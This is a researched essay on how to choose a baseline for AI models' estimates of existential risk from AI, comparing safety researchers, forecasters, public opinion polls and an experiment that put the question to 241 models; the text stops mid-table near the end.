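Good evidence supports the claim that safety researchers have studied the arguments about AI risk most. Field found that many machine-learning researchers didn't know basic terms from the safety literature. Outsiders can't easily catch up by reading, because many of the safety community's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations, according to *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 safety experts. But judging whether AI could kill everyone also requires knowledge of epidemiology,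 warfare and economics, where safety researchers have no general advantage. Someone can also know the arguments for a danger well without knowing the best objections to them.

The claim that study improves judgement is harder to defend for AI risk than for medicine. Doctors see patients recover or die and can correct their mistakes, but nobody gets that kind of correction about extinction. Someone who spends years thinking of ways AI could go wrong may become better at judging them, or may only find them easier to imagine. Still, a person who has never thought about the question is hardly in a better position.

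Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if study is what produced the high estimates.

### The selection objection

People often enter AI safety because they are already worried about AI. Suppose that 1,000 people hear the argument for AI risk and 100 are convinced. If 20% of the convinced people and 1% of the others go to work on safety, the field has 20 convinced members and 9 unconvinced ones. About 69% of the field is then convinced, compared with 10% of everyone who heard the argument, even though nobody has seen new evidence. Hiring, invitations and the decision to answer a survey can each filter the group further.

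Philosophy of religion has a similar problem. In one large survey, about 70% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, but about 70% of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. Perhaps the specialists know something their colleagues don't, or perhaps believers are more likely to choose the subject.

Records of how people changed their minds can help decide between these explanations. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, surveyed philosophers of religion about the influence of upbringing and education. By her figures, 17 had moved from belief to non-belief and 13 the other way, which suggests that study slightly favours atheism. But Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, points out that most of the respondents were theists, so more of them could lose faith than gain it. If, say, 100 had started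 as believers and 39 as non-believers, 17% of the believers and 33% of the non-believers would have changed sides, which would suggest that study favours theism.

The selection objection shows only that agreement among safety researchers adds little evidence, not that they are wrong. The people who worried early may have been the most perceptive, and selection doesn't make their arguments any better or worse.

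### Telling study from selection

If people who work on AI safety give high estimates because they have studied the subject, other people's estimates should rise as they learn more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* recorded how estimates changed at an event at Harvard. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, then a longer conversation in which the host raised counterarguments. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, 9 gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it.

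So the arguments can persuade newcomers, and selection probably isn't the only reason people in the field are worried. But an hour with a leading advocate is a poor substitute for balanced study, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree. Before the event, people who knew more about AI risk didn't give significantly higher estimates than people who knew less, though everyone had chosen to attend.

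Longer study can also make people less worried about a particular danger. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said that since their first year in the field they had lowered their probability for the scenario in which a single system quickly takes over. However, they were relying on memory, and they were estimating the scenario's share of the total risk, so many may only have come to think that other scenarios were more likely.

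The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration studied the other side's case closely and still put the risk at 0.12%, so studying the arguments doesn't lead everyone to an estimate near 25%. But the organizers had picked these people for their scepticism, so their steady estimates, like the safety researchers' worry, are not a fair test of how studying the arguments affects people's views.

A better test would recruit researchers with no settled view, record their risk estimates, pay them to study the best work on both sides for some weeks, and then ask for their estimates again. It would have to include the people who quit halfway, because every survey of the field misses anyone who looks into AI safety, finds it unconvincing and leaves. If the estimates rose to the safety community's level, selection would no longer be needed to explain that level. The test still couldn't show that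 the higher estimates were more accurate.

### Goldman's tests for rival experts

People outside the field have to choose between experts without being able to settle the question themselves. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the experts' arguments, their credentials, their track records, their interests and biases, and whether other experts agree with them.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best of these. A layperson can't now check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can. People can check forecasts of AI progress in the same way, though not forecasts of extinction. The summit's attendees gave a median date of 2033 for AI that can automate more than 90% of jobs, and 22% of them thought it at least as likely as not by 2030. As with the superforecasters, a good record on such dates would be only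 weak evidence of good judgement about extinction.

Counting the experts on each side seems easier, but Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement may be worth nothing. Suppose that one expert is three times as likely to believe in a danger if it is real as if it isn't. Learning of this belief should triple a layperson's odds that the danger is real. The effect of a second expert who agrees depends on this ratio:

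P(second agrees, given that the first believes and the danger is real) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first believes and the danger is not real)

If the second expert would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 2 and the odds double again. If the expert would agree 80% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Goldman's clearest example of the latter is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes.

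Selection can have the same effect on people who think for themselves. If a meeting's organizers invite only people who are worried about AI, the guests will be worried whether or not the danger is real. It would be more informative to know what share of all the people who studied the question became worried, but nobody has measured it.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that deciding by how many experts take each side is often a bad idea, but argues that agreement is sometimes evidence even when people did not form their views independently. That seems right in some cases. If a follower chose carefully among several gurus, that choice is some evidence for the chosen guru's view. The argument doesn't help much with surveys of people who work on AI safety, because the problem is how people came to be in the group.

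Credentials don't settle the matter either. Field notes that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, but Hinton, who also won a Nobel Prize, and Bengio think AI could endanger civilization, while LeCun puts the probability at effectively zero.

A layperson can check whether experts' interests might bias them, but this check counts against both sides. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Safety researchers get funding and status from the belief that AI is dangerous, while many machine-learning researchers earn their living by building it. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, because an outsider can't detect them by asking another member of the field.

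The remaining evidence is the arguments themselves. A layperson who can't judge a technical claim can still notice whether one side answers the other's objections while its own go unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a quick and polished speaker may only be a practised debater. Laypeople can apply this test to AI risk because much of the debate is public, but months of argument in the forecasting studies produced no clear winner. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether laypeople can reliably reach a better justified view when experts conflict.

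The selection objection applies equally to groups with low estimates. A survey of people at a conference on AI hype would probably find very little fear of extinction, and their agreement would be no more informative than that of the summit's guests. Machine-learning researchers may have a milder version of this bias, since people who thought AI likely to destroy humanity might avoid a career in building it. Anyone who rejects the summit's 25% because of how the organizers chose their guests can't treat the 0.12% from the hand-picked sceptics as neutral.

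## Public opinion as a baseline

Selection is less of a problem in a good poll of the public than in a survey of safety researchers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 adults from a panel run by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Pew recruits the panel by drawing home addresses at random and surveys its members on many subjects, so hardly anyone would join out of worry about AI. Pew also weights the answers to match the adult population on age, education, party and other characteristics. But people can still drop out at every stage. Counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, the survey's response rate was 3%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. Some pollsters, such as YouGov, let people sign themselves up for panels, which leaves more room for bias.

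### General concern

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer, and has changed little in the three years since.

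Poll results depend heavily on the answer options. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, while 9% think it does more good and 52% think it does equal amounts of both. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good. Quinnipiac's results have no "equal" category, so people in the middle had to pick a side or give no opinion. A model's answer that AI does more good than harm therefore matches the view of 9% of Americans in the Gallup poll and 34% in the Quinnipiac poll.

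### Extinction

In three American polls from 2026, the share of people who expected AI to cause human extinction, or worried about it, ranged from 27% to 73%. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens around 1 April how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% were very or somewhat concerned. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.

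These figures are compatible. People can think extinction unlikely and still be concerned about it, and something can threaten human survival without ending it. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could easily fall outside the 27% but inside both the 45% and the 73%. The September poll also followed a round of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised its figure.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* thought the wording of YouGov's "how concerned" question probably biased the results. There is some sign that naming AI also affects people's answers. In a separate YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This is slightly lower than the figure for AI, though it should be at least as high because AI is a technology. The gap is small enough to be chance.

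Most people's concern is also mild. Only 18% of YouGov's respondents were very concerned about the end of the human race, while 63% were very concerned about deepfakes and 54% about the loss of privacy. Jain found that just 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI off that list, and this group made up 25% of all voters. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Many of these voters may also not firmly believe what they told the pollster.

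### Regulation

The polls agree much more on regulation. In the YouGov survey, 75% wanted AI to be more regulated and 4% wanted it to be less regulated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 US adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. The margin narrows when the question mentions a drawback of regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026 favoured strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. But mentioning a drawback doesn't always have this effect. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slow AI down.

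Most Americans want slower development too. In February, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In September, Quinnipiac gave respondents four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reached a similar result the same month.

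A model that describes the American public as evenly split on AI regulation is wrong. It would also mislead people if it implied that the public trusts the regulators, because 67% told Pew they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

### The public and the experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct comparison. It reports answers to the same questions from 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, surveyed in the second half of 2024.

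| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

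The public was much more pessimistic about AI overall and about jobs, but no more worried about false information or bias. Majorities of both groups worried more that regulation would be too weak than that it would go too far.

"Experts" here means people living in the US who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences, including some on business, policy and ethics. McClain and colleagues had no reliable figures on the make-up of the field, so they couldn't weight the answers. This matters because 63% of the men expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. If half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%.

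On some forecasting questions, the public gives lower probabilities of disaster than experts do, although the first row of the table might suggest the opposite. The college graduates surveyed in 2022 put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2%, or far lower in "1 in X" form, compared with 3% for the tournament's AI experts. LEAP's public put the chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event at 35%, compared with 62% for its experts. These studies sampled different publics and different experts from Pew's, so the contrast isn't exact, but it is large enough to matter.

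One reason may be that the public expects AI to improve slowly. YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals at various kinds of work, now and in ten years. For scientific research, 26% thought AI was already better and 28% thought it would be better in a decade. The figures for creating software were 34% and 37%. Someone who expects AI to stay roughly as it is has little reason to forecast a catastrophe, but may still dislike what AI is doing to jobs, privacy and the news. Distrust probably adds to the concern, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

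The public feels more alarmed than experts about AI in daily life, but several of its forecasts are no more pessimistic than theirs. The same answers from a model could therefore seem too optimistic when compared with the public's feelings and too pessimistic when compared with its forecasts.

### Scoring a model against a poll

The practice of comparing models with opinion polls largely goes back to Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, who in 2023 took questions from Pew's panel and compared models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. For each question, their score depends on how far one would have to move answers along the scale to turn the model's distribution into the public's:

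score = 1 − (average number of steps moved) ÷ (number of options − 1)

With the options in Pew's June question ordered as excited, equal and concerned, the shares among people who answered are about 9%, 38% and 53%. If a model always answers "equal", 62% of its answers must move one step to match the public, so the average is 0.62 steps and the score is 1 − 0.62/2, or 0.69. If a model always answers "concerned", 38% of its answers must move one step and 9% must move two, so the average is 0.56 steps and the score is 0.72. A model that always answers "concerned" is therefore slightly closer to the public than one that always answers "equal".

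A model would score 1 only if its answers varied in the same proportions as the public's. That standard makes sense for a program that simulates a survey sample, but less sense for an assistant, because a user who asks one question gains nothing from other users getting different answers.

Santurkar and colleagues found that answers from the models of the time differed from the American public's views about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. In later work, da Silva and colleagues also check the differences between groups, while Stray and colleagues test for approval from opposing sides instead of a match with public opinion.

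### Why the public's views might set the standard

One argument for this baseline is that keeping assistants near the public's existing views would limit their influence on public debate. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 42% use them to search for information. If a popular assistant treats AI risk as more or less serious than its users do, each conversation may have a tiny effect, but the effects all push in the same direction. Over millions of conversations, they could shift a country's debate, which nobody gave the company behind the assistant a mandate to do.

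This argument works better for values than for facts. An assistant that corrects a false belief also shifts public opinion, but few people would want it to repeat the false belief instead.

A stronger argument is that, on some questions, citizens have standing that experts lack. An engineer can estimate the chance that a dam will fail, but the people living below it have at least as good a claim to decide what chance is acceptable. The same goes for AI. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians in which 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The questions supply the probabilities, so respondents can answer without forecasting anything.

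Noetel's "4,000 times" figure compares the aviation-level safety that 94% of Australians want with forecasts of the actual risk, so its accuracy depends on those forecasts. He gives a range of 2% to 12% for a catastrophe by 2100 and credits it to people with proven records in prediction tournaments. The figures match those of the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, but the AI experts had no such record.

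People also have a legitimate say in how institutions may treat them. Rutgers reports that between 45% and 54% of Americans think AI should have no part in decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. An expert's knowledge of how accurate such a system is doesn't settle whether a prisoner should have to accept its decision about parole.

### Low information and unstable answers

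Most people know little about AI. When the Rutgers team asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, about the same as guessing. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. This lack of knowledge is a serious objection to using the public's probability estimates as a baseline. It is a weaker objection to using their views on how much risk is acceptable, though even there people need some idea of what they would gain or lose.

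The fear that AI will cause human extinction isn't clearly due to ignorance about AI. In a YouGov survey from late 2024 reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Given the Rutgers results, though, self-reported knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge.

That 36% also comes from a series that has fluctuated. When YouGov asked 20,810 adults the same question in 2023, 46% were concerned, and by April 2026 the figure was back to 45%. Although the two totals are nearly identical, liberals and conservatives have diverged. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Confidence in AI has also shifted by party. The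 Rutgers researchers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026 it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, so a model that matched Democrats in 2024 and never changed would now match Republicans.

Individuals' answers are less steady than the totals. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean everyone kept the same relative position. Some of this instability is probably noise, because the correlation was only 0.56 for how much people had heard about AI, which can't have changed much in that time. The overall share expecting a negative effect fell only from 42% to 39%. A baseline depends on the total, so instability in individual answers does limited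 harm. But totals can also move quickly. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the same two surveys.

People may also change their answers once they hear the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared the answers 89 people gave before and after the Harvard event of March 2026. Their mean probability of extinction or disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. Most people's estimates didn't change, but of the 35 that did, 29 went up.

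The study's participants had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its two authors were the speaker and the host. The study therefore can't show how a random sample would react, or what effect a good talk by a sceptic would have had. The baseline also depends heavily on who is surveyed, even on one campus. Before the talk, 93% of participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

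### Which public, and the danger of an echo

Nearly all of these polls are American, but people use the big assistants all over the world. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed, so a model that matches the American public would seem too worried in much of the world. Matching each user's own country avoids this, but users in different countries then get different answers to the same question about the same global risk. That is defensible for a question about regulation but makes no sense for a probability of extinction, because the risk is the same for everyone.

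A model that always follows the polls would also be no help when the public is mistaken. McClain and colleagues found that 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 62% of experts. A driver deciding whether to retrain needs to hear the reasons for the experts' view, even if most people don't share it.

If people take their views from assistants, later polls will partly measure what the assistants told them, so the baseline will no longer be independent of the models it is meant to check. It is hard to tell whether this has begun. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29% of heavy users of AI expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Using AI may make people more positive about it, or people who already like AI may use it more.

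## A model's answer measured against each baseline

The typical model answer of 10% comes from an experiment that cost about $35. On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the researcher survey's general question to 241 models from 33 developers through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Kauk asked each model the question five times at every reasoning setting it offers, from none to the maximum. Each time, the model had to give a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation.

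### What the models answered

At their default settings, the models gave a median answer of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation, or how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the 1,321 researchers.

These figures slightly understate how much the models differ. Each researcher answered once, while Kauk averaged each model's five answers, which cancels some of the random variation. A rough calculation from his reliability figures suggests that single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

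More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) gave an estimate of 7.0%, compared with 13.2% for one priced at $16. Kauk treats price as a rough stand-in for capability, but expensive and cheap models may also differ in their training.

Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for those released since. More reasoning barely changed the estimates, although the top of the models' ranges was 2.7 points higher at maximum reasoning than at medium. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, but the overall test for differences between regions fell just short of significance.

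The models agreed even more about the cause. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of answers and competitive pressure for 10%, while hardly any answers named organizational failures or malicious use. The safety researchers surveyed in 2020 had no favourite among five scenarios. But Kauk's models had to pick one cause, which exaggerates agreement. If every model gave loss of control a 30% share and each of the other causes slightly less, they would all still name loss of control.

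Kauk used one English prompt and one interface, without web access or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company adds to its chatbot), so people who ask the same models through an app may get different answers. He copied the survey question word for word, but the researchers who took the survey entered a percentage, while the models gave a number between 0 and 1. He also added descriptions of four routes to disaster to the models' prompt, with examples such as AI-designed pathogens and autonomous weapons. Examples can shift people's estimates, and nobody has tested whether these examples shifted the models' estimates.

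### One answer, six comparisons

Suppose a model's answer is 10% and the baseline is 5%. An auditor can subtract the baseline from the answer, divide the answer by the baseline, or calculate an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The answer's odds are 1 to 9 and the baseline's are 1 to 19, so the odds ratio is (1/9) ÷ (1/19), or about 2.1.

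An odds ratio describes the same gap whether the forecasts are given as chances of disaster or of survival. A 10% chance of disaster is double a 5% chance, but the matching chances of survival, 90% and 95%, sound almost the same. The odds ratio is 2.1 for disaster and 1/2.1 for survival. For small probabilities, it is close to the ratio of the probabilities.

| Baseline | Figure | Difference in points | Ratio | Odds ratio | How its question differs from the model's |
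|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, median | 5% | +5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | Same outcome, no deadline |
| Researchers, mean | 16.2% | −6.2 | 0.62 | 0.57 | Same outcome, no deadline |
| Tournament's AI experts, median | 3% | +7 | 3.3 | 3.6 | Extinction only, by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | +9.6 | 26 | 29 | Extinction only, by 2100 |
| College graduates, median | 2% | +8 | 5.0 | 5.4 | Extinction only, by 2100 |
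| Safety leaders at the 2026 summit, median | 25% | −15 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Any cause, before 2100 |

The model overstates the risk relative to four of these baselines and understates it relative to two. Its estimate is furthest from the safety leaders' in percentage points, but furthest from the superforecasters' as a ratio. It is 26 times the superforecasters' figure, while the safety leaders' figure is two and a half times the model's. Critics can therefore cite the ratio to call the model alarmist or the percentage-point gap to call it complacent.

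The college graduates' row also depends on the answer format. The model's 10% is 3 million times too high when measured against their later median of 1 in 30 million.

Only the two rows for researchers compare answers to the same question. The next three rows cover a narrower outcome and a shorter period, so the table probably exaggerates how far the model's answer is from those of the experts, the superforecasters and the graduates.

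Nobody knows how much a time limit changes estimates of AI risk. It made little difference among the researchers, for whom AI Impacts reports a mean of 14.4% for the next 100 years and 16.2% with no limit, with a median of 5% for both. But the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave a far higher figure for the next thousand years than for this century, though for a broader set of outcomes. An auditor therefore can't apply the researchers' small adjustment to everyone.

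The safety leaders' question differs in counting nuclear war and pandemics, which raises their figure, and in setting a deadline, which lowers it. Without these differences, their median might have been above or below 25%.

Some of the baselines also rest on few people. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals for the tournament's medians, which indicate how much each median might have changed with a different sample of similar people. For the AI experts, the interval runs from 0.49% to 10%, so the model's answer could be anywhere from equal to their median to 20 times as high. For the superforecasters, it runs from 0.10% to 0.75%, and the model's answer is 13 times even the top of that range. Sampling error could therefore explain the model's gap from the AI experts, but not its gap from the superforecasters.

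### Where 10% ranks among people

Of the researchers who got the same question, 47% answered 10% or more, so the model's answer ranks near the middle of theirs. The ratio of 2 makes it seem far from the typical researcher's.

Grace and colleagues describe this share inconsistently. One sentence in their paper refers to people who gave more than 10%, while the abstract and a figure caption refer to people who gave at least 10%. The answers to the loss-of-control question show that "at least" is correct, because the share was 51% and the median was 10%. If 51% had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too.

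About 53% of researchers therefore gave a lower answer than the model. The paper doesn't report how many gave the same answer as the model, exactly 10%, which is a popular round figure. If 14% did, then 33% answered higher, and the model's answer matches those of researchers between the 53rd and 67th percentiles. That is somewhat above the middle, but not extreme.

Doubling an answer from 5% to 10% changes its rank so little because hardly anyone gave a figure between the two.

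Comparing by rank can also make a gap look larger. The middle half of the safety leaders answered between 14% and 50%, so an answer of 10% falls in the bottom quarter of that group.

Using the same two sets of answers to one question, an auditor could truthfully report that most models overstate the risk or that nearly all of them understate it. At least half of the models, and probably many more, were above the researchers' median. But the 95th percentile of the models' answers was 15.8%, so about 95% of the models were below the researchers' mean of 16.2%.

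### Other ways to pool the answers

The median and the mean aren't the only options. Forecasters often combine probabilities with the geometric mean of odds. They turn each person's probability p into odds, multiply the odds of all n people together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p ÷ (1 − p)

The method is appealing because it gives weight to differences between small probabilities. In an ordinary mean, it barely matters whether an optimist answers 1% or one in a million, though these are very different opinions.

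The drawback is that one person can decide the result. The members of the made-up group from the start answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 14% and 60%. The 0% answer has odds of zero, so the product is zero and the pooled estimate is 0%, whatever the other four believe. If that person had answered 0.1%, the pooled estimate would have been 4.0%. At one in a million, it would have been 1.0%. In all these cases, the median is 5% and the mean is about 16%.

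This problem arises with the real researchers' answers. The middle 90% of them starts at 0%, so at least about 66 people must have answered 0%, which corresponds to odds of zero. According to Kauk, answers also went up to 100%, which corresponds to infinite odds. Zero times infinity is undefined, so the geometric mean of the odds can't be calculated from the raw answers.

An analyst using the method must first replace the extreme answers, and the choice of replacement affects the result. If exactly 5% of researchers answered 0%, entering them as one in a million instead of 1% would lower the pooled odds by about 37%. Neither replacement is clearly right, because some of these researchers may have rounded down from half a percent, while others may think AI can't possibly destroy humanity.

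The models' answers are so close together that their median and mean are almost identical, so the choice of pooling method matters mainly for the human answers. An auditor should choose the method before seeing the models' answers, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the one that gives the expected verdict.

### A central answer from a divided group

A person who asks several assistants about the chance of extinction and hears 8%, 10%, 10% and 12% could reasonably conclude that informed opinion is nearly settled. Each answer is close to the middle of the researchers' answers, but those ranged from 0% to 100%. Recent models' answers are less spread out, which makes this mistake more likely.

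The problem extends beyond AI risk. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests and opinion surveys to models, describes a persistent mismatch between models' answers and the distribution of human opinion. Some of the research it covers suggests that better prompts, calibration and further training can make this mismatch much smaller. That would help someone who uses a model to simulate a survey, but not a user who asks a single question.

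An assistant can convey disagreement among researchers more simply by reporting it. The 90% ranges that Kauk requested express a model's uncertainty about its own estimate, not that disagreement. A model could give a narrow range around 10% and still report that one in twenty researchers answered 70% or more.

### Recall or judgement

A model's answer may also match a survey's results because the model was trained on them. AI Impacts published the 2023 results by early 2024, and about 98% of Kauk's models appeared in June 2024 or later, so their training data could easily have included the survey's question and its answers.

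Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. This is a crude measure of recall because he searched only for those words. The search would count an explanation that said researchers had not solved some technical problem, and it would miss a survey that a model recalled but did not mention.

If the models were simply repeating the answer to the question they got, they would have answered 5%. Kauk thinks their 10% plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. Models may also get survey figures wrong. In an informal poll hosted by the software company Opper, the model Grok 4 put the risk at 10%, citing the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for which it gave a median of 10% and a 90% range of roughly 2% to 30%. The survey's median for the general question was 5%, and the 10% median was for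 the question about loss of control. The actual 90% range was 0% to 70%.

Opper's users ran two such polls, each with about 50 models. In the first, they told the models to reason for themselves and not just parrot other people's estimates, and Opper summarized the result as 10% to 20%. In the second, they barred expert estimates entirely and told each model to build its own mathematical model of the risk. The median was 21%, and the answers ranged from about 1% to 64%. DeepSeek V3.2 gave 10% to 20% in the first poll and 64% in the second.

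This wide range suggests that published estimates help keep the models' usual answers close to one another. But the evidence is weak, because the second poll changed several instructions at once, and telling a model to ignore published estimates can't remove them from its training. When a model multiplies four or five guessed probabilities, small differences between the guesses also become large differences in the result. The models didn't always follow their own calculations either. Grok 4 calculated 7.8% but reported 12% after adding a vague allowance for unexpected events. Both polls asked about catastrophes and extreme suffering as well as extinction, so neither poll's figure is comparable with Kauk's.

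If a model's answer merely repeats what it recalls of researchers' views, its agreement with them adds no evidence about the true risk. The answer may still represent their opinions fairly well. But someone who wants to know what researchers think would do better to ask the model that directly, because they can check the reply against the published figures.

Kauk proposes testing for recall by withholding published estimates from a model's training. An easier test will be possible when AI Impacts publishes its 2024 round. If the new median differs from 5%, and models trained after its publication give answers closer to it than models trained before, recall is the likely reason.

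### Economists as a better-documented baseline

Such a test already exists in economics, where a standing panel has answered policy questions since 2011. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with 179 leading economists on 885 propositions about subjects such as trade, taxation and finance. The economists had given 45,983 answers on a five-step scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Gürdal and Torul told each model to answer as an expert academic economist, whereas Kauk gave his models no role.

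The panel has advantages over the surveys on AI risk. It polls the same kind of people year after year on hundreds of questions, so one oddly worded question can't decide the result. It also keeps adding questions after a model's training ends. But the panel supplies expert opinion, and most of its members can be wrong.

The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, chose the economists' most common answer on 65% of questions, and the worst, Grok 4.1, did so on 45%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the most common answer on 97% of questions. This second test is lenient because a program that always answered "Agree" would pass whenever the economists' most common answer was "Uncertain", "Agree" or "Strongly Agree".

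Matching the economists' most common answer didn't mean matching their range of opinion. Economists who gave an opinion chose "Strongly Agree" about 16% of the time and "Uncertain" about 26% of the time. The models chose "Strongly Agree" only 0.1% of the time, but they also chose "Uncertain" less often, at 12.5%, and reported more confidence, at 7.5 out of 10 compared with the economists' 5.8.

Match rates fell after 2019, but the models did worse mainly on contested questions rather than on recent events in general. When Gürdal and Torul took account of how divided and uncertain the economists were, about 74% of the decline disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

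Low match rates result partly from the scoring method. If 40% of economists choose "Agree" and the rest are spread across the scale, an economist picked at random from those who answered would match the most common answer only 40% of the time. A single "expert answer" is therefore a poor baseline when experts are divided, and a low match rate on such a question doesn't show that a model reasons badly. Experts are more divided about extinction than about most economic policies.

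Gürdal and Torul tested for recall by comparing each model's error on questions from just before and just after the end of its training data. A model that had memorized the panel's results should suddenly do worse on the later questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by an amount that chance alone would produce about once in 36 tests. Claude 3 Haiku showed no such jump. Both models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that recall can be measured and may differ between models.

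The audit also found slants that a match rate would not show. Answers from 13 of the 15 models agreed more often with market-oriented economists than with interventionist ones. An auditor with the researchers' full set of answers could run the same check for AI risk by testing whether a model's estimates are closer to those of researchers who studied in Asia (median 10%) or in North America or Europe (median 5%).

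The models' explanations often expressed stronger opinions than the answers they chose. Gürdal and Torul measured this by comparing each explanation with sample arguments for all five positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test, wrote these samples, which may have favoured Claude models. Still, the result suggests that audits of AI risk could miss important differences if they record only a number. Two models could both answer 10%, even if one emphasises catastrophe in its explanation and the other dismisses it.

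### The baselines in other audits

Several other recent audits of how models treat AI avoid human opinion altogether.

| Audit | What the models answered | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Kauk | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Researchers' answers from October 2023 |
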